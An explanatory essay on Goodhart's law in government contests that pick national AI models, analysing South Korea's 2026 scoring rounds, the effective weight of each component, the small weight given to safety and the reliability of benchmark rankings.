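# Goodhart's law in government contests that pick national AI models

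## Goodhart's law and the national AI contest

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975, and people have since applied it to school examinations, hospital statistics and citation counts. A newer case is government support for artificial intelligence. Several governments now hold contests to decide which AI developers get public money and computing power, and South Korea uses test scores to help decide who stays in.

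The reasons for holding a contest start with a shortage of chips. Training a large model takes many specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and a ministry that divided its supply among all applicants would leave each with too little. South Korea offered its chosen teams 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100s in the first year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams*. The European Union offered a single winner at most 2.5% of the capacity of its shared supercomputers for one year, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026).

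Officials also have trouble judging the entries themselves. South Korea's ministry required its contestants to build their models "from scratch", which ruled out taking a foreign model and training it further. Around the turn of 2026, three of the five teams faced complaints that they had borrowed foreign work. One critic said that a model from the startup Upstage was derived from a Chinese one. Upstage opened its work to public verification, and the critic apologised. Digital Today, a Korean technology outlet, reported that some observers blamed the ministry for never defining the criterion clearly, and an industry official wanted more expertise in the evaluation. With a numerical score, a ministry can seemingly avoid such disputes, and officials can cite the score when a well-known company loses and its customers wonder why.

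These contests compare foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Nobody can test every use, so evaluators usually rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A composite index, such as the privately compiled Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), combines several benchmarks into one figure. Any such figure is a proxy, something measured and rewarded in place of the thing wanted. In a benchmark tournament, scores based partly on benchmarks decide which developers keep public support.

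In a composite score, a component's effective weight, meaning how far it can move the ranking, depends on the spread of its scores as well as on its nominal points. Safety can therefore carry many points and still have little effect on the ranking. Suppose a contest gives 20 points for safety and 10 for coding, and every team scores between 18 and 19 for safety, while coding scores range from 2 to 9. Safety can then separate teams by at most one point and coding by up to seven, so safety has a seventh of coding's influence despite carrying twice the points.

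### From the money supply to the model ranking

Goodhart's remark arose from central banks' trouble with monetary targets in the 1970s. The banks had picked their targets because past figures showed a steady relationship between the money supply and other things they cared about, but these relationships then broke down. In a later account, reposted online as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart allowed that the oil shock and the swings in inflation and house prices would have weakened them anyway. But he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets. Gerald Bouey, the governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart jokingly stated as a law that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

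The best-known version is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded it this way in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on the audit of British universities, drawing on an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin. Her version is broader than Goodhart's and more absolute, because Goodhart spoke of a tendency.

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is closely related to Goodhart's law and probably older. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote Campbell's claim that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Goodhart and Strathern described damage to the measure, but Campbell thought the activity suffered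 too. In a model contest, that would mean engineers spending months on the wrong work.

One of Campbell's examples closely resembles a benchmark tournament. A school experiment in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Most people thought this scandalous, but they disagreed about whether it was acceptable to drill pupils on similar questions from other tests. Both practices occur in AI development under other names. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. Training on the test task means training on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks without copying its items, and people still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

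### Four ways a score parts from quality

Manheim and Garrabrant complain that the law's popularity has left its meaning vague, and they distinguish four mechanisms. In their basic setup, a regulator has a goal, G, that it cannot observe directly, so it observes a metric, M, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold. In a model contest, the regulator is the ministry, M is the score, and the threshold separates the eliminated team from the rest.

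Regressional Goodhart is the simplest mechanism and the only one that nobody can avoid. Write

score = quality + error

and suppose that quality and error vary independently from team to team, each on a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Scores then have a variance of 2, and quality supplies half of it. On average, therefore, half of any team's lead over the field is quality and the other half is error:

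expected quality = score × 1 / (1 + 1)

A team that scores 2 above the mean has an expected quality of only 1 above it.

Nobody has cheated in this example. The error could come from the examiners' choice of questions, or from a prompt format that happened to suit one model. Such luck averages out to zero over the whole field, but the winner's luck is positive on average because a lucky team is more likely to win. With five teams, the top score will on average be about 1.64 above the mean, made up of 0.82 of quality and 0.82 of error, whereas the best of the five teams will have an average quality of 1.16. With ten teams, the top score rises to about 2.18 and the winner's error to 1.09, so the score overstates the winner's quality by more in a larger field. In a final between two teams under these assumptions, the worse one wins a quarter of the time.

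The ministry should still use the scores. If every team's score is equally noisy and the ministry has no other information, the top scorer is the best bet, though the ministry should expect less of it than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because one can "just use Bayes", which here means discounting each score according to how noisy it is. But this requires knowing how noisy each score is. Suppose one team's error has a variance of 4 and its rival's has a variance of 1. A score of 3 from the first team then implies an expected quality of 0.6, while a score of 2 from the rival implies 1.0. The raw scores rank these two teams in the wrong order, and a single run of a benchmark gives at best part of the information needed to correct the ranking.

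The result also depends partly on the assumption of a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error and finds only a very weak effect when the error follows a normal distribution. If the error instead has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, enormous errors are more likely, and among the highest scores, a higher score goes with lower quality. Which case a model contest resembles is an empirical question. A leaked test might well produce thick-tailed errors, close to zero for most teams and very large for one.

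In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the score into a range where its old relation to quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A benchmark can have a similar limit. When models already answer nearly every question correctly, many of the remaining "mistakes" may be errors in the answer key, and a team gains the last few points by matching those errors. The relation can also fail because people have observed it only in ordinary cases. Exam scores and usefulness may rise together among models built for general use, but a model built only for exams may score higher without being more useful. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the change in behaviour is sharp.

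Causal Goodhart requires the ministry to do more than choose among finished models. Officials might notice that models that do well on Korean history quizzes also serve Korean users well, because both strengths come from training on a lot of Korean text. If the officials then bought a large bank of quiz questions and gave it to every team, quiz scores would rise without any improvement in service to users, and the quiz would no longer identify the models trained on the most Korean text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training language models against an automatic judge, has a similar example. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers run long, but selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. This could happen in South Korea, where the ministry supplies training data to the teams it later ranks.

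Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. When the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive, Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, which may not be true, that a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed them. In their model, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric, so a company that wanted paying customers now also wants contest points. It may put test items into its training data, or it may try benchmaxxing, which is tuning a model to raise its score on particular benchmarks more than its general ability.

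A team may also, without breaking any rule, train twenty versions of its model and submit the one with the best benchmark score. The team has then selected for lucky error, and the ministry does so again when it compares the submissions. A longer test would reduce the role of luck, but it would not correct the score of a team that had seen the questions.

### How governments choose

South Korea launched its programme in June 2025, aiming to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). That August the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams after reviewing documents and presentations: Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It planned to evaluate them every six months, partly on benchmark scores, and to cut the field to four, then three, then two in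 December 2026. By September 2026 three teams remained: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". Reports followed that his ministry was reconsidering the final round and thinking about a separate company to build a more powerful model. Bae replied that the third evaluation would go ahead as planned.

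The 95% target has no definite meaning until someone picks the tests, because it has to be 95% of some score. Picking them makes the proxy, a score on those tests, part of the goal. The target also moves whenever the leading companies release better models.

Other governments lean much more on plans.

India selects developers from proposals. The IndiaAI Mission had received 506 by the end of April 2025 and chose developers after a multi-stage expert evaluation, according to *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model*. The largest grant, ₹988 crore (about $112 million), went to BharatGen, a consortium under IIT Bombay and one of eight projects reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. An official told applicants that the money would depend on milestones, according to Outlook Business'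 *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*, so results affect payment after selection.

Japan also uses proposals. Its economy ministry, METI, and the research funding agency NEDO have run GENIAC since February 2024, providing computing power in successive cycles to applicants who answer a public call and are selected. The fourth cycle has 16 projects. For one of them, the company ABEJA proposed an AI agent for car maintenance, as Washinmura's *ABEJA Selected for Fourth Phase of NEDO's 'GENIAC' Project* (2026) describes.

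The European Union's Frontier AI Grand Challenge chose one proposal for a model that did not yet exist. The prize went in June 2026 to EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). Applicants had to have built models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and had to promise one with at least 400 billion. CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge* (2026) also lists full alignment with the EU's AI Act among the conditions. On paper, this is close to a safety gate, a minimum safety standard that a contestant must meet whatever its other scores, but a proposal can only promise to meet it.

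Germany's contest eliminates teams in stages, as South Korea's does, but uses different judges. The federal innovation agency SPRIND funds up to ten teams, then six, then three, over 24 months, with up to €15.5 million for each team in the last stage. A jury of researchers, founders and investors reviews the results after every stage, according to SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI*. The jury also decides who enters and who stays, according to the organisers' page *Meet the jury*.

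According to their organisers' public descriptions, India, Japan and the EU choose on proposals, while Germany relies on a jury's assessment of proposals and progress. South Korea used proposals to choose the entrants, then eliminated some based partly on scores. Goodhart's law still applies to choosing on proposals, because a well-written plan is also a proxy. Parameter count is another. The EU call encouraged a design known as Mixture-of-Experts, which runs only part of the network for each query. A team using it can reach 400 billion parameters without making a model that uses all of them on any one question. Unlike a set of plans, however, a benchmark tournament gives a ministry finished models to rank, so South Korea is the place to look for the effects of ranking.

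Those effects matter most for safety and reliability, which are hard to reward. If a contest scores only capability, and capability is independent of safety among the entrants, the winner will on average be as safe as a team picked at random. If the safer teams tend to be less capable, perhaps because careful testing takes engineers away from other work, the winner will on average be less safe than that. The obvious remedy is to include safety in the score, with enough effective weight to change who wins. But a safety score is itself a proxy, and the contest gives every team a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest. Can such a contest reward models that are safe and reliable, or only models that score well on tests of safety and reliability?

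## How South Korea scored its contestants

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has ranked its contestants twice, in January and August 2026. Both times it gave 40 of the 100 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert committee's judgement and 25 for the opinions of people who had tried the models. It also required every model to be independent of foreign work, and a team that failed this requirement was disqualified whatever its score.

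### The first round

The 40 benchmark points had three parts, according to Digital Today. Ten were for the National Information Society Agency (NIA) benchmark, which covered mathematics, knowledge and the understanding of long texts. The agency also tested reliability and safety with South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Twenty were for 13 internationally recognised benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, instruction following and agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps). For the last ten, evaluators used five benchmarks to compare each model with its own team's "global target model", so these points did not directly compare the teams.

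The expert committee's ten members read the teams' technical reports and training logs. For the user score, 49 people with experience of AI, including the heads of startups, tried websites that ran on the models. They judged how useful the models were in practice and how much they cost to run.

LG AI Research won with 90.2 points, while the five teams averaged 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. LG came first on every part, though it tied on two of the three benchmark parts. Its lead over the average was larger on the user score (4.2 points out of 25) than on the benchmarks (3.2 points out of 40).

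LG received all 25 user points. It seems unlikely that 49 people all gave it top marks, so the ministry may have given the best team full marks and scaled the other teams' scores to match. It did not scale scores this way in August, when the choice of scale mattered a great deal.

The ministry eliminated NC AI because of its low score. Naver Cloud's score put it in the top four, but the ministry also eliminated it, for breaking the independence rule. The project notice had asked for a domestic model whose developers had done everything from design to pre-training, the long first phase of training on broad data.

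The ministry judged a model's independence on technical, policy and ethical grounds. On the technical side, a team could use open-source components, but it had to discard their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and train new ones from scratch. The policy aim was for South Korea to be able to keep developing and running the model in any situation, free of outside control. On the ethical side, a team had to disclose its references and comply with the licences of whatever it used.

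Naver Cloud had used open-source encoders, the parts of a model that turn video and sound into numbers it can process. The Korea Times reported that the encoders' licences allowed this, but Naver had not met the requirement to train from newly initialised weights. The company accepted the decision and chose not to compete again.

The independence rule was pass/fail, and the ministry eliminated a team for failing it even though it had scored that team's model among the best four. The ministry had planned to drop only one team, so it recruited a replacement, the startup Motif Technologies.

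### The second round

The ministry rewrote much of the scoring for August. It replaced the 13 common benchmarks and the individual targets with the AAII, worth 25 points, and raised the NIA benchmark from 10 points to 15. It also split the user score between expert users (15 points) and a new panel of the general public (10 points). According to Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*, the ministry called this a "moving target" approach, in which goals and criteria change every six months as AI advances. (Dokpamo is a Korean abbreviation of the programme's name.) The ministry said it had consulted all four teams several times and that none had objected to the final plan.

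The AAII combines nine tests into a score out of 100. Agents make up 34% of it, coding 24%, scientific reasoning 24% and general ability 18%, according to 이 (2026), in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, a column on whether Motif's objections to the result were valid. The index covers only English text. The NIA benchmark covered Korean, and Kim (2026) described it as confidential in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*.

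The expert committee gave up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for achievements and plans, and 15 for wider impact. The impact score covered each model's record of use in the field, which put newcomers at a disadvantage. Kim (2026) explained in *Ministry of Science and ICT Reveals Reasons for Motif’s Rejection* that the ministry therefore let Motif count its older models as well. For each team, the ministry dropped the highest and lowest of the committee members' scores and averaged the rest.

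The expert users were 49 heads of AI startups. The public panel was 185 people the ministry chose at random within quotas for age and sex. Members of both groups tried the models and scored each one from 1 to 5.

*Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) gives the full results. The last column below is the best team's score minus the worst team's on each component.

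| Component (points available) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAII (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 4.1 |
| NIA benchmark (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| Expert committee (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 | 2.4 |
| AI-expert users (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| General public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| **Total (100)** | **70.6** | **69.9** | **69.0** | **65.8** | **4.8** |

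Motif led the AAII with a raw score of 47.4, ten points ahead of Upstage, but came last on every other measure. Upstage finished second overall without coming first on any measure. LG had won the benchmarks in January, but seven months later it came last on the AAII, behind two teams it had beaten. The new test may explain LG's fall, but the teams had also entered new models, so the scores alone are not enough to tell.

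The three surviving teams each received access to about 1,000 B200 chips for the second half of the year. The ministry put the cost at about 40 billion won per team.

On 18 August the ministry named the surviving teams but gave only average scores and gaps. According to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*, it withheld the names of the category winners because naming them after the first round had raised their reputations by more than their scores warranted and risked stigmatising the other teams. The ministry named the category winners on 20 August, after complaints about transparency, and released every team's scores on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed.

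### Which points decided the result

The ministry did not publish an analysis of effective weight. The calculations from here on use its scores, but they are not official.

The expert committee controlled the most points, 35, but its scores for the four teams differed by at most 2.4 points. The 49 expert users controlled 15 points, and their scores differed by up to 3.2. Per available point, the users had about three times the committee's influence on the ranking.

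The five spreads add up to 12.3. The AAII had 25% of the nominal points but accounts for a third of that total. The two user panels together also had 25% of the points, and they account for 41% of the total. The committee had 35% of the points but accounts for 20% of the total. The NIA benchmark, the only component with its own safety tests, had 15% of the points and accounts for 6% of the total.

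Motif missed third place by 3.2 points. Its lead over LG on the AAII was worth 4.1, but it lost 0.1 to LG on the NIA benchmark, 2.4 with the committee, 2.9 with the expert users and 1.9 with the public:

4.1 − (0.1 + 2.4 + 2.9 + 1.9) = −3.2

The AAII was the only component with a spread greater than this margin. If the ministry had left out the committee's score, Motif would still have finished last, 0.8 points behind LG. If it had instead left out the expert users' score, Motif would have finished last by 0.3 points, or by 1.3 if it had left out the public's.

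Without the two user panels, Upstage would have had 51.8 points, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1, so LG would have been eliminated. Motif trailed LG by a combined 4.8 points on those panels, more than the margin between the two companies.

Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif was eliminated mainly because of lower usability scores, and also that the public's scores were not decisive, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). The arithmetic is consistent with both statements, because the two user panels together decided the result but the public panel alone did not.

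The government also said it was hard to call any one category decisive, because the differences were so small. That is fair for the committee's score, but not for the user evaluation, which was a single category in the ministry's scheme.

### What counts as full marks

Critics of the result focused on the AAII. Motif's raw score was 16 points above LG's, but the gap shrank to 4.0 points in the combined benchmark score because the ministry converted scores out of 100 into scores out of 25, dividing everyone's by four. Park (2026), in *[Op-Ed] Three-Way Race for the Top Spot*, questioned the smaller gap before the full scores came out, and thought it highly likely that Motif had lost much of its lead on the NIA benchmark's Korean-language and safety questions. Motif lost 0.1 points there.

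To 이, the smaller gap seems a sound correction, because nobody knows quite what a 16-point gap on the AAII means and carrying it straight into the result would be a statistical error. The premise is reasonable, but dividing by four is a poor way to act on it. As the last section explained, a correction for uncertainty would discount noisy scores more than precise ones. The ministry converted the users' marks in the same proportional way, so SK Telecom's 189 out of 245 from the expert users became 11.6 out of 15, with no discount for the small panel. The AAII's low weight may still have been wise, but it was not based on an estimate of the AAII's error.

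The more consequential choice was to set full marks at 100. Kim (2026), in *National AI Team Fails at ‘Point Allocation Design’*, noted that even leading models struggle to exceed 50 on the AAII, so about half of the 25 points were out of reach for everyone. Suppose the ministry had instead given the best entrant all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion:

AAII points = 25 × raw score / 47.4

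Upstage would then have received 19.7 points, SK Telecom 18.5 and LG 16.4. With every other score unchanged, LG would have been eliminated and Motif would have finished third.

The ministry would not have needed to go that far for Motif to overtake LG, which happens once full marks correspond to a raw score of about 56 or less. If the ministry had set full marks at the score of the world's best model, the threshold might well have been near 56. This would also have suited the programme's stated aim of reaching 95% of the leading models' performance.

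But this rescaling changes only the component that Motif won, and the best team fell short of full marks on the other four as well. If all five components are rescaled so that the best team on each gets full marks, Motif is eliminated again, by 0.6 points. A more thorough method gives the worst team on each component zero and the best team full marks, so that each component's effective weight equals its nominal points. Motif then finishes far behind, because it came last on four of the five components.

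| Team | Official total | Best gets 25 on the AAII only | Best gets full marks on all five | Worst gets 0, best gets full marks on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 70.6 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 77.7 |
| Upstage | 69.9 | 80.2 | 92.7 | 71.5 |
| LG AI Research | 69.0 | 77.6 | 90.3 | 60.7 |
| Motif | 65.8 | 78.9 | 89.7 | 25.0 |

The low scores on the AAII give some reason to single it out. The best team earned 76% of the available points from the public, 77% from the expert users, 84% from the committee and 89% on the NIA benchmark, but only 47% on the AAII. More than half of the AAII's scale therefore went unused. However, the last method in the table stretches a gap of 0.7 on the NIA benchmark to 15 points, and a gap that small could be mostly noise.

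Motif would therefore still have been eliminated under two other scales that treat all the components alike, but not under one that favours the AAII. The ministry had set its scale in advance, and the four teams had not objected. Even so, the order of third and fourth place depended partly on the arithmetic choice of what counted as full marks.

### How little safety could count

The NIA benchmark covered mathematics, general knowledge, long passages, task execution, Korean, reliability, safety and social safety. If the eight areas had equal weight, the last three together carried 5.6 of the contest's 100 points:

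15 × 3/8 = 5.6

The ministry's earlier summary had listed seven areas, with only one for safety. On that basis reliability and safety would have carried 4.3 points.

These points were unlikely to change which teams survived. Motif lost 2.3 points on the entire NIA benchmark. A perfect score in all eight areas would have raised its total to 68.1, below LG's 69.0. If the ministry had left the benchmark out, the four teams would have finished in the same order.

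A team could still have advanced if its model had failed most of the reliability and safety questions, unless the committee or the users noticed the problem and marked it down. SK Telecom finished 4.8 points above Motif. If it did equally well in all eight areas, and the areas had equal weight, reliability and the two safety areas gave it about 5.0 points. It could have lost nearly all of these points and still advanced. LG could have lost more than half of its points in these areas and stayed ahead of Motif.

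The models may have differed in safety by more than the spread of 0.7, because a team could gain on safety what it lost on mathematics. LG did relatively well on safety and on long passages. Upstage was strong in mathematics, instruction following and reliability, and SK Telecom in knowledge and Korean. The ministry's release, as Kim reported it, listed these strengths without the scores behind them, so outsiders cannot tell how far apart the teams were on safety, or how Motif did.

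It is also unclear how the NIA scores were converted into points. Upstage had the highest raw total, 732.4, but received 13.3 points, while SK Telecom had 728.7 and received 13.4. Scaling the totals would have kept them in order. Multiplying them by about 0.0181 reproduces the published scores for Upstage, LG and Motif, but gives SK Telecom 13.2.

The discrepancy of 0.2 may have arisen because some areas counted for more than others. If so, safety's share could be larger or smaller than 5.6 points. The discrepancy did not change any contestant's rank, but it is more than a quarter of the benchmark's whole spread. An outsider with the area scores and their weights could check both the conversion and safety's share.

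Elsewhere in the scoring, the committee's 10 points for strategy and technology covered five items, including technology for making models safe and reliable. If the five had equal weight, this item was worth 2 points. The committee could award those points for a team's methods even if the resulting model behaved unsafely.

서 (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*, lists nine tests in the AAII, none of which is a dedicated safety test. The closest is AA-Omniscience, which measures how accurate a model's knowledge is and whether it hallucinates (presents false statements as fact). LG ranked ninth in the world for suppressing hallucinations, according to Han and Kim (2026), in *[Exclusive] Second Round of Dokpamo*, but had the lowest AAII score of the four. If only the AAII had been given a more generous scale, the contest would have eliminated LG, which did well on hallucinations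 and on the NIA's safety questions, and kept a team whose safety results are unknown.

LG stayed in the contest under the official scoring, but its safety was hardly the reason. LG beat Motif by 0.1 points on the NIA benchmark as a whole.

A minimum standard for safety would have made the weights and scales matter much less. The ministry already had a process for applying minimum standards. In August it again checked every model against its minimum for independence, but the criteria it announced included no minimum for safety.

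## The case for choosing by public benchmark score

Motif finished last in August but first on the AAII, the only component that also compared the Korean models with American and Chinese ones. A ministry could give a score like that much more weight, or choose by it alone. The case for doing so rests more on how hard it is to check anything else than on how good benchmarks are.

### What a public score offers

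Artificial Analysis runs all nine of the AAII's tests itself instead of relying on developers' reports. The columnist 이, who thinks Motif's objection mostly fails, considers this a clear merit. Anyone with the same model, questions and settings can repeat such a test and should get a similar score. 이 concedes that the expert committee's written judgements are a small sample and that their reasoning is hard to reproduce. The column proposes measuring usability by how often a model completes set tasks, which would make the jury's work more like a benchmark.

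Scores are also easier to produce. Once a test exists, scoring another entrant takes mainly computing time, whereas the August user evaluation needed more than 200 people.

The programme aims for 95% of the leading models' performance, so comparison with foreign models matters a good deal. Public benchmarks allow this comparison, which a jury marking only four Korean models cannot provide. In July, a preview of Motif's model scored 44 on the AAII, level with V4 Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입* (서, 2026). The August version scored 47, which ranked it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026).

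Officials also find an outside score hard to manipulate. They still choose the index, its weight and the score that earns full marks, but if they announce those choices in advance, an official who dislikes a contestant cannot lower its score afterwards. 이 adds that an outside tester reduces quarrels about subjective marking and suspicions of leaks. However, this gives some power to a private company that also sells custom benchmarking.

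Finally, a test score does not depend on reputation. When Motif announced its score of 44, it was about 18 months old, had 30 developers, and had been in the programme for about five months, using some 700 government-supplied chips. The committee's points for a record of use in the field, by contrast, favoured established companies. Still, Motif got those chips only because the ministry had already picked it as a replacement team. Its score made it hard to overlook once it was in the programme, but a contest that hands out computing power before testing anyone is not really open to unknown entrants.

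### What Motif asked for

Motif accepted its elimination, then reversed itself nine days later, according to 유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*. In the formal objection it announced on 27 August, the company asked for a reassessment but said it was not trying to overturn the result or reach the third round. According to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, Motif requested the detailed scores and the experts' criteria and reasoning. It asked why a major global benchmark and the expert evaluation had produced such different results, and whether the user tests had been blind, since testers who know whose model they are using may favour a familiar brand. It also challenged the formula that had shrunk its AAII lead over LG.

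Motif tied these requests to the programme's purpose. It said it wanted agreement on that purpose and pointed to the 95% target as the core goal, according to 유 (2026), in *모티프테크놀로지스, 독파모 2차 평가에 이의제기···"기준·결과 공개해야*. The argument is that if the goal is to approach the world's best models, the test that includes those models should count for more.

The ministry answered that the programme also values practical use. Kim Kyung-man, who heads its AI policy office, accepted the AAII's credibility but pointed to the separate testing of Korean, safety and reliability, according to 김 (2026), in *모티프, 독파모 탈락 이의신청…해외선 '벤치마크 무용론'*. This reply is weak because the four teams' scores differed little on the separate test.

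Motif's complaint about the formula is not very strong either, because the company had not objected to the scheme beforehand. The request for reasons is harder to dismiss, because the score table that the ministry released that evening shows how far the committee put Motif below LG, but not why. An official at another participating company told 장, 김 and 이 (2026), in *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례*, that outsiders could not tell how the ministry had picked the experts or what standards they had applied. The same official made what is probably the best argument for scores in the dispute, which Motif did not make, by warning that cutting the benchmarks' weight would only increase the share of these unclear judgements.

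Other participants were less sympathetic, and one said Motif would have kept quiet if it had passed. The same person objected to naming the judges, because a named judge could not serve again and South Korea has so few suitable experts that organisers had considered foreign professors. That seems a fair reason to keep the names private, but it does not justify withholding anonymous marks and a paragraph explaining them.

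Kim Kyung-man had said that the review would focus on whether the procedure was improper (서, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*). On 10 September the government agency handling the appeal told Motif, which had asked for reasons, that it had dismissed the objection. *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명* (김, 2026) reported that the notice gave no findings on the points Motif had raised and that the ministry said it would explain separately.

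Strictly speaking, this is an argument for disclosure, and a jury can also publish its reasons. But a sceptic can check a benchmark score by running the test again, while they can only judge whether a jury's reasons sound right.

### Rankings that outlast scores

Defenders of benchmarks argue, with good reason, that a test can still rank models correctly even after years of competition have made its scores unreliable. If the ranking were unreliable too, running the test again would be of little use.

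The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers had competed for years on the same test photographs in the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 collections, and many people suspected that the models had become fitted to those pictures. To check this, Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

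The order of the models, however, barely changed. The leaders tended to lose the least accuracy, when they should have lost the most if reuse of the old photographs had mainly rewarded models tuned to them. A one-point lead on the old photographs became a lead of more than one point on the new ones. Recht and his coauthors attributed the drop to the new photographs being slightly harder.

Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants could test their models repeatedly on one set of data, which determined a public ranking. A separate set, used only once, determined the final ranking. Contestants who had fitted their models to the first set should have done worse on the second. The researchers compared the two rankings and, somewhat to their surprise, found "little evidence of substantial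 overfitting".

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who worked on the Kaggle study, treats rankings as the main thing benchmarks provide in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A harder test lowers every model's score but need not change their order. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Hardt and several of the same colleagues offered a further reason to rely on rankings, because they found that models tend to make the same mistakes. Questions that two models both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap between their scores, so chance affects the gap only through the questions on which they differ.

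Suppose two models would answer 75% and 73% of all possible questions correctly, and a test draws 1,000 of them. The typical chance error in the gap is

√((share of questions on which they differ − gap²) / number of questions)

If the two models' mistakes are independent, the models differ on 38.5% of questions. The error in the measured gap is then about 2 points, as large as the true gap, and the worse model comes out ahead about 15% of the time. If they differ on only 10% of questions, the error is about 1 point and the worse model comes out ahead about 2% of the time. Each model's own score is equally uncertain in both cases.

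### Do language models keep their order?

Model rankings mostly hold when benchmark questions are reworded. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested a range of language models on paraphrased benchmark questions. On average, a model gave more than one answer across the different wordings for 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Scores fell, but the ranking stayed relatively stable, much as it had on ImageNet.

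Rankings hold up less well when the test changes. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models in extended conversations across European languages and compared the order of five models with their order elsewhere. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they agree on the order of exactly half the pairs of models, which for five models is five pairs out of ten.

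| Compared with | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (users vote between answers) | 0.60 | 8 of 10 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 0.40 | 7 of 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 0.20 | 6 of 10 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 0.00 | 5 of 10 |

GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam are both part of the AAII. The paper rightly calls these tau values "descriptive rather than significant", because ordering five models at random would give a tau of at least 0.60 about 12% of the time. A government with four or five contestants has the same problem when it checks whether two of its tests agree.

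Top-ranked models may hold their positions across benchmarks more consistently than the rest. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) used three benchmarks to rank models that grade other models' answers. Many changed places from one benchmark to another, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on all of them.

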